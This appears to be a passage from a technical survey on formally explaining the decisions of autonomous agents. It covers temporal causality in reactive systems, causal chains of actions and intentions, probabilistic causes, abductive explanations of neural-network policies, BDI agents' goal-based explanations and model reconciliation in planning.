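The models so far have a finite list of variables, but an autonomous system may run indefinitely. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* that if we add a variable for every input at every step, infinitely many events may count as causes, which nobody could use as an explanation.

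A minimal change can also fail to exist. Their example is an arbiter, a component that grants users access to a shared resource. Suppose one user requests access at every step and keeps receiving grants forever. To prevent the endless grants, the requests would have to stop at some point. A run in which they stop after 1,001 steps is closer to the actual run than one in which they stop after 1,000, and it prevents the endless grants just as well. Whatever the stopping point, a later one gives a closer run. There is therefore no closest run without the effect, and the counterfactual test cannot be applied.

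Coenen and colleagues therefore treat causes and effects as properties of whole sequences. A cause is a property of the inputs, such as "requests never stop coming", and an effect is a property of the outputs. Their definition follows the three clauses of actual cause:

- PC1: The actual run has both the cause property and the effect property.
- PC2: For every closest input sequence that lacks the cause property, the effect fails too, if necessary after resetting some outputs to their actual values.
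- PC3: No narrower property meets PC1 and PC2.

The distance measure used to define closeness must fit the cause property, so that closest sequences exist. The definition can expose a faulty design. For example, some arbiters alternate between users and ignore their requests. Such an arbiter appears to work correctly on a run where every request happens to coincide with a grant, but the grants continue when a user's requests are removed, so the requests did not cause them.

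Coenen and colleagues prove that a single run is not enough to determine whether something is a cause. Their argument compares two systems that share a run in which input a never occurs and event e does. In the first system a would have prevented e, but in the second nothing could have, so the absence of a is a cause of e only in the first. Every run of the second system is also a run of the first, so the second system meets every requirement on individual runs that the first meets. Checking whether something is a cause therefore requires a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on a set of runs.

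Finkbeiner and colleagues use a definition adapted from work of 2024 that does not have to find a closest run. It starts with a similarity relation. Let A be the set of actions that one is allowed to change, for instance one bidder's bids. Two runs differ at a pair (action, step) if the action occurs at that step on one run but not on the other. A run π″ is at least as similar to the actual run π as π′ is if every difference between π″ and π is also a difference between π′ and π. The temporal cause of an effect ψ on π is then a set of action sequences:

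- A sequence π′ belongs to the cause if ψ holds on every run of the system that is at least as similar to π as π′ is and agrees with π on all actions outside A.

A run made by changing some of the actions on the actual run belongs to the cause if the effect still occurs under those changes and every subset of them.

The paper's worked example is a Dutch auction that stays open for steps 0, 1 and 2. Only Bidder 1 bids, at steps 0 and 2, and wins. The effect is "eventually, Bidder 1 wins", and A contains only Bidder 1's bids.

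| Bidder 1 bids at | Changes to the actual run | Wins? | Would a selection from the changes lose? | In the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | none | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | remove the bid at 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | remove the bid at 0 | yes | no | yes |
| no step | remove both bids | no | yes | no |
| 1 | remove both bids, add one at 1 | yes | yes, removing both | no |

The temporal cause is therefore "a bid at step 0 or at step 2". The last row shows the purpose of the similarity relation. A bid at step 1 would also have won the auction, but it played no part in this win. The definition excludes it because a losing run lies between the actual run and the run where that bid wins.

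The definition also handles the arbiter. As long as infinitely many requests remain, restoring some of the removed ones cannot stop the grants, so the temporal cause of the endless grants is that requests never stop coming. However, the definition is less able to distinguish a cause from its backup. Suppose a user requests access at the first two steps and gets a single grant, in response to the first request. If the effect is "eventually a grant", Coenen and colleagues' definition can identify the first request as the cause, because it allows the arbiter to be reset to what it actually did afterwards. The later definition does not allow this, so it gives the cause as "a request at the first or the second step". An engineer can avoid the problem by describing the effect more exactly, as a grant at the second step.

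### Mental states in the causal chain

Another group of researchers identifies causes from the history of actions, without using counterfactuals. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a sequence of actions, each with preconditions and effects. The direct cause of an outcome is the action that made it true, provided that the outcome stayed true until the end of the sequence. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the direct cause possible or created the conditions in which it had its effect. Working backwards from the outcome gives a causal chain.

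*Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) illustrates this with a driverless car whose collision avoidance system can be hacked, after which any turn damages the car. The car drives to junction J, turns there, gets hacked, drives on to junction K and turns again. The turn at K is the direct cause of the damage. The hack belongs to the causal chain because it made the turn at K harmful, and the two drives belong to it because they got the car to K. The turn at J does not belong, because the car had not yet been hacked. A second hack after the first would not belong either, because the first had already made turns harmful. The logic thus handles the Billy and Suzy problem without freezing variables.

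Khan and Soutchanski count this in its favour. They repeat a criticism that most rival definitions come from analysing a few simple examples and then adjusting the definition to fit. But their chains are also limited. The events in a chain were enough to cause the damage, yet removing one may not prevent it, because the second hack would cause it instead. An investigator can therefore learn from a chain how the damage came about while the manufacturer still doesn't learn what would have prevented it. A chain can also include events as uninformative as the running engine, such as the drive to the first junction. And the car itself may not know the chain. If it cannot rule out that its system was corrupted from the start, then as far as it knows, the turn at J may have caused the damage.

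*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) extends a 2021 definition by Khan and Lespérance so that an agent's intentions can have causes too. In Khan's example, a controller warns a rescue drone about a thunderstorm at one location and asks it to visit another, and the drone flies there. The direct cause of the visit is the action of flying there, but this is hardly useful as an explanation. Khan therefore traces the intention behind the flight to its own cause, the controller's request three steps before the flight.

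This comes much closer to what an operator would want to know, although the explanation stops at the request and leaves out the thunderstorm. Khan suggests one could go on to the controller's intention, and from there perhaps to the controller's commitment to safety. Each step depends on a separate program that recognises the intention behind an action, which Khan treats as a black box. If this program attributes the wrong intention to the drone, the rest of the chain will be wrong, even though every logical step is sound.

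### When the outcome depends on chance

When chance is involved, the question "What would have happened otherwise?" may have no single answer. Finkbeiner and colleagues partly allow for this. In the auction that Bidder 1 lost, a bid one step earlier would have led to a random tie-break, which Bidder 1 could have won, so the failure to bid then is part of the temporal cause of the loss. But their models contain no probabilities, so the result would be the same whether the chance of winning the tie was 1% or 99%.

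An alternative is to require only that a cause C make its effect E more likely. Researchers can apply this test to a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. A policy σ fixes the agent's choices, so every event has a probability under it. Reaching C raises the probability of E under σ if Pr_σ(E | C) > Pr_σ(E). A strict version requires this inequality to hold under every policy that can reach C.

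Suppose that an accident message arrives on 10% of drives, and that the car can choose between a fast mode and a scenic mode at the start:

| Mode | Side road, given a message | Side road, given no message | Side road, all drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Scenic | 90% | 95% | 94.5% |

In fast mode, the message raises the probability of taking the side road from 18% to 90%. In scenic mode, the message lowers that probability slightly. The message therefore does not count as a cause under the strict version, even on drives in fast mode. A designer who wants a statement about the car in general may prefer the strict version, but a driver who asks about today's route presumably wants the comparison for the mode the car was in.

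A fact can also raise the probability of an event without causing it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defined explanations in 1988 as facts that make the explanandum more likely. Halpern and Pearl object that a falling barometer would then explain the rain, although pushing the needle up would not stop the rain. In the car, the accident symbol raises the probability of the detour just as much as the message does. To tell them apart, we need the probability of the detour after an intervention such as [S ← 1], not its probability among the drives on which the symbol happens to appear.

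Even with interventions, the test compares probabilities over many possible drives, while the driver wants to know about one. Suppose that in fast mode, given a message, the software responds to it by taking a detour on 80% of drives. On another 10%, it loses the message but takes the same detour because of faulty map data. On the remaining 10%, the car stays on the freeway. On a drive where faulty map data led to the detour, the message still raised the probability of the detour but did not cause it.

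Halpern and Pearl handle this by putting all the chance in the context. The actual context is unknown, but everything within each context is determined, so the ordinary definition of actual cause applies. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) extends the approach to a probabilistic logic with explicit actions. On a drive in fast mode with both a message and a detour, the message was the actual cause with probability 0.8/0.9. Halpern and Pearl would call it a partial explanation with a goodness of about 0.89. It is not a full explanation because the map data was the cause on one such drive in nine.

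## Which inputs are enough to guarantee the agent's choice?

The causal definitions need a model whose equations someone has written down. Many autonomous agents instead choose their actions with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training, and it is hard to tell from the weights why the network made a choice. But one can still ask which of the network's inputs were enough to guarantee that choice. A set of inputs that is enough is called an abductive explanation, or sufficient reason.

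Let v be the actual input, with features v₁ to vₙ, and let N(v) = c be the network's choice. A set E of features is an abductive explanation of the choice if it meets this condition:

- For every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in E, then N(x) = c.

The definition works for any function, not just a network. In the earlier model of the navigation system, an accident message leads to the detour regardless of the map data. So on a drive with a message and sound map data, the message alone is an abductive explanation. On a drive with both a message and a faulty closure in the map data, each is an abductive explanation by itself.

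The set of all inputs always meets the definition, so researchers look for smaller sets. An explanation is minimal if removing any one input would break the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer inputs. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and two possible choices, c₁ and c₂. When all three inputs are 1, c₁ scores 15 and c₂ scores −4, so the network chooses c₁.

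| Inputs held at 1 | Guarantees c₁? | An input that gives c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| first | no | (1, 0, 0) |
| second | no | (0, 1, 0) |
| first and second | yes | none |
| third | yes | none |

The first and second inputs together guarantee the agent's choice, but neither does alone, so they are a minimal explanation. The third input guarantees the choice by itself, so it is a minimum explanation.

A contrastive example is a set C of features whose values can be altered to change the choice while every feature outside C keeps its actual value. The new choice can be any other, whereas Miller's contrastive cause requires a particular foil. In the toy network, the second and third inputs form a contrastive example, since setting both to 0 gives (1, 0, 0), for which the network chooses c₂. The first and third inputs form another.

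Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive example. Suppose an explanation E and a contrastive example C had no feature in common. Changing the features in C would then leave every feature in E at its actual value, so the choice would stay the same. But some change to the features in C does alter the choice, which is a contradiction. In the toy network, the third input belongs to both contrastive examples, and the explanation consisting of the first and second inputs shares one feature with each.

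Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every contrastive example is an explanation, because changing only the other features cannot change the choice. A program can therefore collect contrastive examples and compute the smallest set that overlaps with all of them, known as a minimum hitting set. This is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly, because small changes to the input often change a network's output, which makes small contrastive examples easy to find.

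### Explaining several steps

An agent's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose it passes through the states s₁ to sₖ and takes the actions a₁ to aₖ. A transition relation T specifies which states can follow a given state and action. Bassan and colleagues define a k-step explanation as a list E₁ to Eₖ, with one set of features for each step, that meets this condition:

- For all states x₁ to xₖ, if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, and each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ at every step.

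The transition relation T excludes sequences that the environment cannot produce. For an agent on a grid, it might require that each move take the agent one cell and that the target stay still. If T allows some impossible sequences, the explanation is still valid but may contain unnecessary features. If T excludes something that can happen, such as a moving target, the guarantee may be false. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that interpreting a method's guarantees requires knowing which aspects of the loop between agent and environment the method keeps.

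In the paper's two-step example, T requires only that the third input keep its value. The toy network receives (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 1), and chooses c₁ both times. If we explain each step separately, the explanation is the third input each time. But fixing this input at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, so the explanation for step 2 can be empty. The corresponding contrastive example has to change the third input at both steps. The network then receives (1, 1, 0) and still chooses c₁, but it chooses c₂ when it receives (1, 0, 0) at step 2.

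### Checking and finding explanations

A neural-network verifier is a program that determines whether any input meeting one condition leads to an output meeting another. To check a candidate explanation, one fixes its features at their actual values and uses the verifier to search for an input that leads to a different choice. If none exists, the candidate is an explanation. This problem is NP-complete, so solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

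A greedy search finds a minimal explanation with one query per feature. It starts with all features and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping a feature only if its removal would let the choice change. In the toy network, the search keeps only the third input if it tries them in the order first, second, third, but keeps the first and second if it tries them in reverse.

Bassan and colleagues compare four ways of extending the search to k steps:

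- **One-shot:** Link k copies of the network through the transition relation and treat the whole run as one decision. Each query then involves a network k times as large, and finding a minimum explanation may take exponentially many queries.
- **Independent:** Explain each step separately and join the results. The queries are small and the result is valid, but it may contain redundant features.
- **Incremental:** Fix every feature at every step, then remove features from step 1, step 2 and so on. While all later steps are fixed, removing features from step i cannot change any later action without first changing aᵢ. Each query therefore has to check only aᵢ, and it contains the network only once. A minimum explanation still requires going through all the explanations of each step.
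- **Reversed:** Find contrastive examples for single steps, then work backwards to see whether earlier steps could lead to them. Some can occur by themselves, some require changes to earlier inputs, and some can never occur. The minimum hitting set of the real ones is a minimum explanation. In the worst case the time is exponential in k, but the search is short if each step depends on only a few earlier ones.

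They tested these methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid using eight inputs: its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a real robot platform whose controller has nine inputs: seven distance readings from a laser sensor, plus the angle and distance to the target. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. They recorded 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps on GridWorld and 100 runs of 6 to 8 steps on TurtleBot. They counted the first step of each run, the first two steps and so on as separate cases, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step.

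| Explanation sought | Method | GridWorld: mean time | Mean size | Solved | TurtleBot: mean time | Mean size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | one-shot | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | independent | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | one-shot | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
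| Minimum | independent | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
| Minimum | incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum | reversed | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

Explaining steps independently was fast but gave explanations up to five times as large. Only the reversed method reliably found minimum explanations within the time limit. The averages exclude cases that timed out, so they do not cover the same cases. This probably doesn't fully account for the one-shot average of 14 on GridWorld, since two methods that both return a smallest set should return sets of the same size wherever both finish.

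The best explanations were quite small. In one eight-step GridWorld run with 64 input values, five were enough to guarantee the agent's whole path. Four were position inputs at the first step, and the fifth was a sensor reading at the sixth step.

The researchers also tested LIME and SHAP, popular methods that score the importance of each input without giving a guarantee. Each could select as many features as the formal explanation contained. For single decisions, LIME's selection was a valid explanation in 15% of cases on GridWorld and 20% on TurtleBot, and SHAP's was valid in 2% and 23%. For sequences of two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1% on either task. The test is strict, because one wrong feature is enough to make a selection of the smallest possible size fail, and neither method was designed to find sufficient sets. Still, the results show that the inputs ranked most important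 usually do not guarantee the choice.

### Larger networks

Since 2023, most work on scaling has dealt with single decisions about images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network whose explanations are also valid for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to show whether a feature can be left out of the explanation, the program splits some of the merged neurons again. The method reduced computing time by 36% to 56%, but an explanation for a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

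*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes many features at once. Testing each feature separately cannot show that this is safe. In the toy network, either the second or the third input can vary alone without changing the choice, but varying both can change it. The program therefore calculates an upper limit on the features' combined effect. On one traffic-sign network, it found explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the earlier program VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), took 185 seconds and averaged 338 features. Because the limits are cautious, the faster program may keep features that it could have removed. Adding an exact final check raises its time to 138 seconds. *FAME* also presents the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs.

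An explanation that lists several hundred features is a long answer to "why?". The VeriX+ paper leaves it to future work to evaluate how useful explanations are to humans, as opposed to how large they are.

These programs also guarantee less than the original definition does, because they let the features outside the explanation change only by up to a small limit ε. *VeriX* (2022) used a limit of 5% for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. That covers modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather. This guarantee would not help a driver who wants to know what her car would have done without the accident message, because the message is either there or not and cannot change slightly.

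Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that the closest alternative output often determines the explanation, even when that alternative is harmless. A network may come closest to mistaking a stop sign for a no-passing sign, but mistaking it for a 60 km/h sign would be much more dangerous. Their program, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous alternative. It ranks the features by how strongly they affect the choice between the two signs, then finds the longest run of top-ranked features that can all change by ε without switching the output to that alternative. The result is the reverse of an abductive explanation, since it lists inputs that may change rather than inputs that must stay the same. This list may be more useful to a safety engineer, but it doesn't guarantee that the network won't choose a third output.

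### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Strict explanations tend to be long because a single exception breaks the guarantee. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a loan application. A strict explanation of the approval might need six facts about the applicant, including citizenship and length of employment. Two facts, income and debt ratio, might ensure the same decision for 98% of applicants who share them. The paper cites psychological findings that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, so the shorter explanation may be the only one an applicant can use.

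In general, a set S is a probabilistic explanation with threshold δ if

Pr(N(x) = c | x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ,

where x comes from some chosen distribution of inputs. With δ = 1 and a distribution that covers every input, this is essentially the strict definition. For lower thresholds, the result depends heavily on the distribution. An explanation that holds for 98% of all applicants may hold for far fewer applicants at a particular branch.

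Relaxing the guarantee does not necessarily make the search easier. Adding a feature to a strict explanation never breaks it, but adding one to a probabilistic explanation can. The car in the earlier example takes a side road on 94.5% of drives in scenic mode, but on only 90% of those with an accident message. With a threshold of 92%, the mode alone explains the side road, but the mode and the message together do not. The greedy search relies on added features never breaking an explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding even a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, although finding a minimal strict one is easy. They prove that the search becomes efficient, even for neural networks, if the explanation has to work on average over a fixed set of recorded inputs. But such an explanation describes the network's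 general behaviour and may not fit the decision somebody is asking about.

### Inputs that cannot occur

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), most work on formal explanations assumes that all inputs are possible. If a delivery robot receives the day and month as separate inputs, an explanation of its choice would have to hold even on 30 February. The explanation can therefore include features that matter only in impossible situations. Proponents of these methods accept this criticism, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes how to address it by inferring constraints on the inputs and requiring the guarantee only where they hold. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) shows that minimal explanations and minimal contrastive examples are still each other's minimal hitting sets under such constraints. For runs of several steps,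 the transition relation already excludes some impossible inputs.

Constraints make abductive explanations smaller because the explanations have to hold for fewer inputs. But engineers usually don't know the constraints and have to infer them from data. A rule that holds throughout the training data may fail in an unusual situation on the road, which is when somebody is likely to ask for an explanation.

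A correct constraint can also make a symptom count as an explanation. Suppose the navigation software also receives the state of the map display as an input, but ignores it. Under the constraint that the accident symbol appears only when a message has arrived, fixing the symbol as present guarantees the detour. The symbol is then an abductive explanation, although it does not influence the detour in the causal model. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) criticises earlier work for ignoring dependencies between explanations and proposes three new types of explanation for handling constraints.

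### More than one right answer

A decision can have several minimal explanations, and the order in which a program tries to remove features can determine which one it finds. This gives the company that runs the program some control over the answer. If a loan decision has one minimal explanation that includes citizenship and another that does not, the company can try to remove citizenship first and report only the second. Asking for a minimum explanation reduces this freedom, but several explanations may tie for the fewest features. A regulator could ask for all minimal explanations, though there may be very many.

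*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) obtains a unique answer by changing what counts as a reason. It first considers reasons that are sets of events, where an event is an input at a particular step, and the effects they explain are stated in temporal logic. There can be more than one minimal sufficient set. For example, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each a minimal sufficient reason for the broken bottle, although only Suzy's is an actual cause. A minimal set may also not exist. In the earlier example of the arbiter with endless grants, any infinite set of requests guarantees the grants, so one can always remove another request.

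Like Coenen and colleagues, they therefore also allow properties of the whole input sequence, such as "requests never stop coming". They prove that every effect has exactly one minimal reason of this kind, which is the weakest condition on the inputs that guarantees the effect in that system. However, this reason is the same for every run on which the effect occurs. For the detour, it would be "a message or a faulty closure", regardless of which one occurred today. An engineer may want this general condition, but the driver would not learn from it why her car left the freeway.

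### Inputs without a purpose

An abductive explanation also leaves out what the agent was trying to achieve. The GridWorld agent receives the target's coordinates, so an explanation may include them, but it would list them just as it would an obstacle reading. A user could not learn from the list that the agent was heading for the target. In training, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, but the reward is not an input to the network, so no abductive explanation can include it.

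Koriche and colleagues add some of the missing information by giving each feature a weight and a direction. In their example, a bank charges an applicant 8% interest. Her low debt ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate, and her short credit history adds 11. The applicant learns which fact counted against her and by how much, but not why the bank charges more for a short credit history.

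## Can an explanation be defined by the agent's goals or the user's expectations?

Someone watching the GridWorld agent would probably say it was heading for the target. People explain each other's actions the same way. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, they mention what the person wanted, what the person believed, and what the person liked or disliked about the action or its outcome. He calls this last kind of reason a valuing. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use these three kinds of reason in *Why Bad Coffee?* to define explanations of what software does.

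The definition applies to BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans they have adopted). A "belief" here is a stored statement, such as "the microwave is open", so the definition does not depend on whether software can really believe anything.

### Reading reasons from a goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows the ways a BDI agent can reach a goal. The lowest nodes are actions, each with preconditions that must be true beforehand and postconditions that are true afterwards. The nodes above them are goals. The agent completes some goals by completing every child node, and others by choosing one of several options and completing only that one. An option may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

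The running example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get bad but free coffee from a kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's. It can get good coffee in Ann's office if she is there, or buy very good coffee at a shop if it has money.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a recent version of the definition. The full explanation of an action X contains:

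- **Goals:** every goal above X in the tree, except the choices. "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee".
- **Beliefs:** the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, unless an earlier step brought them about; the conditions on X and on the goals above it; and, at each choice, the unmet conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Valuings:** at each choice, a preference for the selected option over every other option that was available.

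Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The question "Why did you get your own card?" then has a six-part answer:

| Part of the answer | Kind | Also answers "Why not a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | goal | no |
| I had my own card | belief | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | no |
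| Ann was not in her office | belief | no |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | valuing | yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | no |

A contrastive question narrows this answer. If the question is "Why X rather than F?", Winikoff removes the goals and conditions that lie above both X and F, because they cannot explain the difference. He keeps the closest choice above both, since that is where the agent decided between them. He also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that X was the first action to surprise the user. For the question about a colleague's card, this leaves two of the six parts.

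If the user names no foil, the answer combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have chosen. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, however long the full one became.

These answers leave out when a condition changed. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari add this for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. Their program finds the plan behind the action and the plan that would have produced the foil. It then lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires and searches the log for the last event that made each one false. In one test, an autonomous vehicle turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. The program traces this to the moment the vehicle dropped the right turn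 from its route, after a report of heavy traffic.

### Is an explanation better than none?

Early surveys suggested that people like explanations with valuings. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. The odds that people preferred an explanation were about eleven times as high when it included a valuing, such as a preference for the fastest way home. Including beliefs or goals raised the odds less. The favourite explanation combined beliefs and valuings and was longer than some of the others, so people were not simply choosing the shortest.

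Winikoff's 2026 study also included people who received no explanation. He recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104.

Participants read about a robot making pancakes (scenarios 1 to 3) and a drone helping with search and rescue (scenarios 4 to 6). One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received none. All participants rated their trust in the systems and said whether each system had done what it should. The two groups with explanations also rated the explanations and their own understanding. At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

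| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive or full | preference | contrastive in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, no significant difference in 5 and 6 |
| Contrastive or full | quality and level of detail | no significant difference |
| Contrastive or full | trust, on a five-point scale | contrastive higher for both systems (medians 3.5 and 3.0 for the robot, 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone) |
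| Contrastive or full | belief that one understands | contrastive higher in scenario 2 only |
| Contrastive or full | confidence that the system acted correctly | contrastive higher in scenarios 1 and 2 |
| Some explanation or none | trust | no significant difference |
| Some explanation or none | confidence that the system acted correctly | full explanations worse than none in scenarios 3 and 4; otherwise no significant difference |

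So explanations had no clear benefit over saying nothing, and full ones sometimes did harm. In scenarios 3 and 4, participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, yet those who had received full explanations were less confident in the system than those who had received none. These results are a particular problem for anyone who designs explanations by asking people what they like. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off.

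A badly chosen foil may account for some of the other results. In scenario 3, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why it did not toss the pancake. A participant who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil.

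The study measured opinions, and the experiments on temporal logic showed that people can be confident without understanding. Winikoff also regards both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a success. A study of whether explanations produce appropriate trust would need systems that sometimes make mistakes, so that participants have reason to trust them less.

### Do the goals drive the behaviour?

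A goal explains an action only if it helped to produce the action. A BDI agent's goals can meet this condition because the goal tree describes the program the agent runs. For example, if the coffee agent had not adopted the goal of getting kitchen coffee, it would not have fetched the card.

Valuings are less secure because Winikoff's definition infers a preference whenever the agent passes over an available option, even if the software just took the first usable plan in its list. In that case, "I preferred the kitchen" would reflect only the order of the plans in a file. Winikoff uses a separate node type, which produces no valuings, for options with a fixed order, but this helps only if whoever draws the tree labels the node correctly. Davies and Esfandiari admit that when several plans are usable, their program cannot always determine why the agent selected one unless the software also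 logs the reason. Winikoff and colleagues' earlier version is better in this respect because it records each option's quality, price and distance and can identify which of these decided the choice.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) looks for the reasons behind a decision in what would have happened otherwise. Its agent schedules hospital nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules. The penalty is 7 points for leaving one nurse on a night shift that needs three, and 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference. When someone asks about an assignment, the program checks schedules without it to find the undesirable event that the assignment avoided. For example, a nurse named Zelda works only day shifts, and any other shift would break the rule that records her preference. Another nurse, Howard, has no stated preferences. If swapping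 one of his shifts adds no penalty, there may be no reason of this kind for the shift he got, and the program should report that.

The objection is most serious for agents without explicit goals. Winikoff suggests that his method might extend to these agents by modelling their observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. But several goals can fit the same behaviour. An agent that always finds its target beside a green wall may be heading for the target or for the wall, and a person would have to move the target to find out which. Khan's causal analysis of intentions would have the same problem.

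### Correcting the user's model

The second approach, model reconciliation, starts from what a particular user expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticises earlier planning software for delivering a "soliloquy", justifying its plan with its own model and ignoring the user's.

A planning model M contains a starting state, a goal, and actions with preconditions, effects and costs. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot has a model M_R, and its plan π is optimal in that model. The user has a model M_U, in which the plan may look wasteful or impossible. A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns M_U into a new model M′ and meets two conditions:

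- Every change agrees with M_R, so the robot does not tell the user anything that its own model contradicts.
- C(π, M′) = C\*(M′), so the plan is optimal in the user's new model.

Chakraborti and colleagues also allow partial explanations, which only bring the plan closer to optimal. The later textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in a way that requires the plan to be optimal in the updated model.

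A delivery robot takes a 12-step route. The user's map shows an 8-step route through a corridor, but she does not know that the corridor is blocked. Telling her about the blockage makes the 12-step route optimal in her model, as long as she knows of no other shorter route.

An extended version of the example adds a 10-step route through a storeroom. The user thinks the storeroom door is locked. It is actually unlocked, but a crate behind it blocks the way. Her model therefore differs from the robot's in three places.

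| What the user learns | Shortest route in her model | Does the 12-step plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 steps, by the corridor | no |
| the corridor is blocked | 12 steps | yes |
| the corridor is blocked and the door is unlocked | 10 steps, by the storeroom | no |
| the corridor is blocked and there is a crate in the storeroom | 12 steps | yes |
| all three facts | 12 steps | yes |

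"The corridor is blocked" is a minimally complete explanation, because no smaller set of changes makes the plan optimal. However, it stops working if the user later learns that the door is unlocked. An explanation is monotonic if it still works after the user learns any of the remaining differences. The smallest monotonic explanation here mentions the corridor and the crate but not the door, because the crate blocks the storeroom whether or not the door is locked.

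The differences can also concern what actions do. The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling a user that driving requires a tucked arm explains why the robot tucks it. But if she later learns that the torso must be low too, and does not know that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again.

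Short explanations can be slow to find, because a program may have to try many combinations of changes. In tests on BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem, the two models differed in ten places. Minimally complete explanations contained two or three changes, and monotonic ones contained three to five. On one problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

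Optimality is also a demanding condition. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities such as speed, so no program can find the best plan in every case. It also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. The user with the blocked corridor may be satisfied to learn that her route would fail, without proof that no other route is better.

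### Experiments with blocked paths

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in a second paper with the same main title, using maps of a disaster site where rubble blocked some paths. In the first experiment, participants saw the true map, a plan, and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark whatever changes would convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 participants given no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

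Participants were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some comparing the plan's cost with that of alternatives. For the delivery robot, such a note might say that the detour adds four steps. The formal explanation does not include this comparison, so the user has to work it out.

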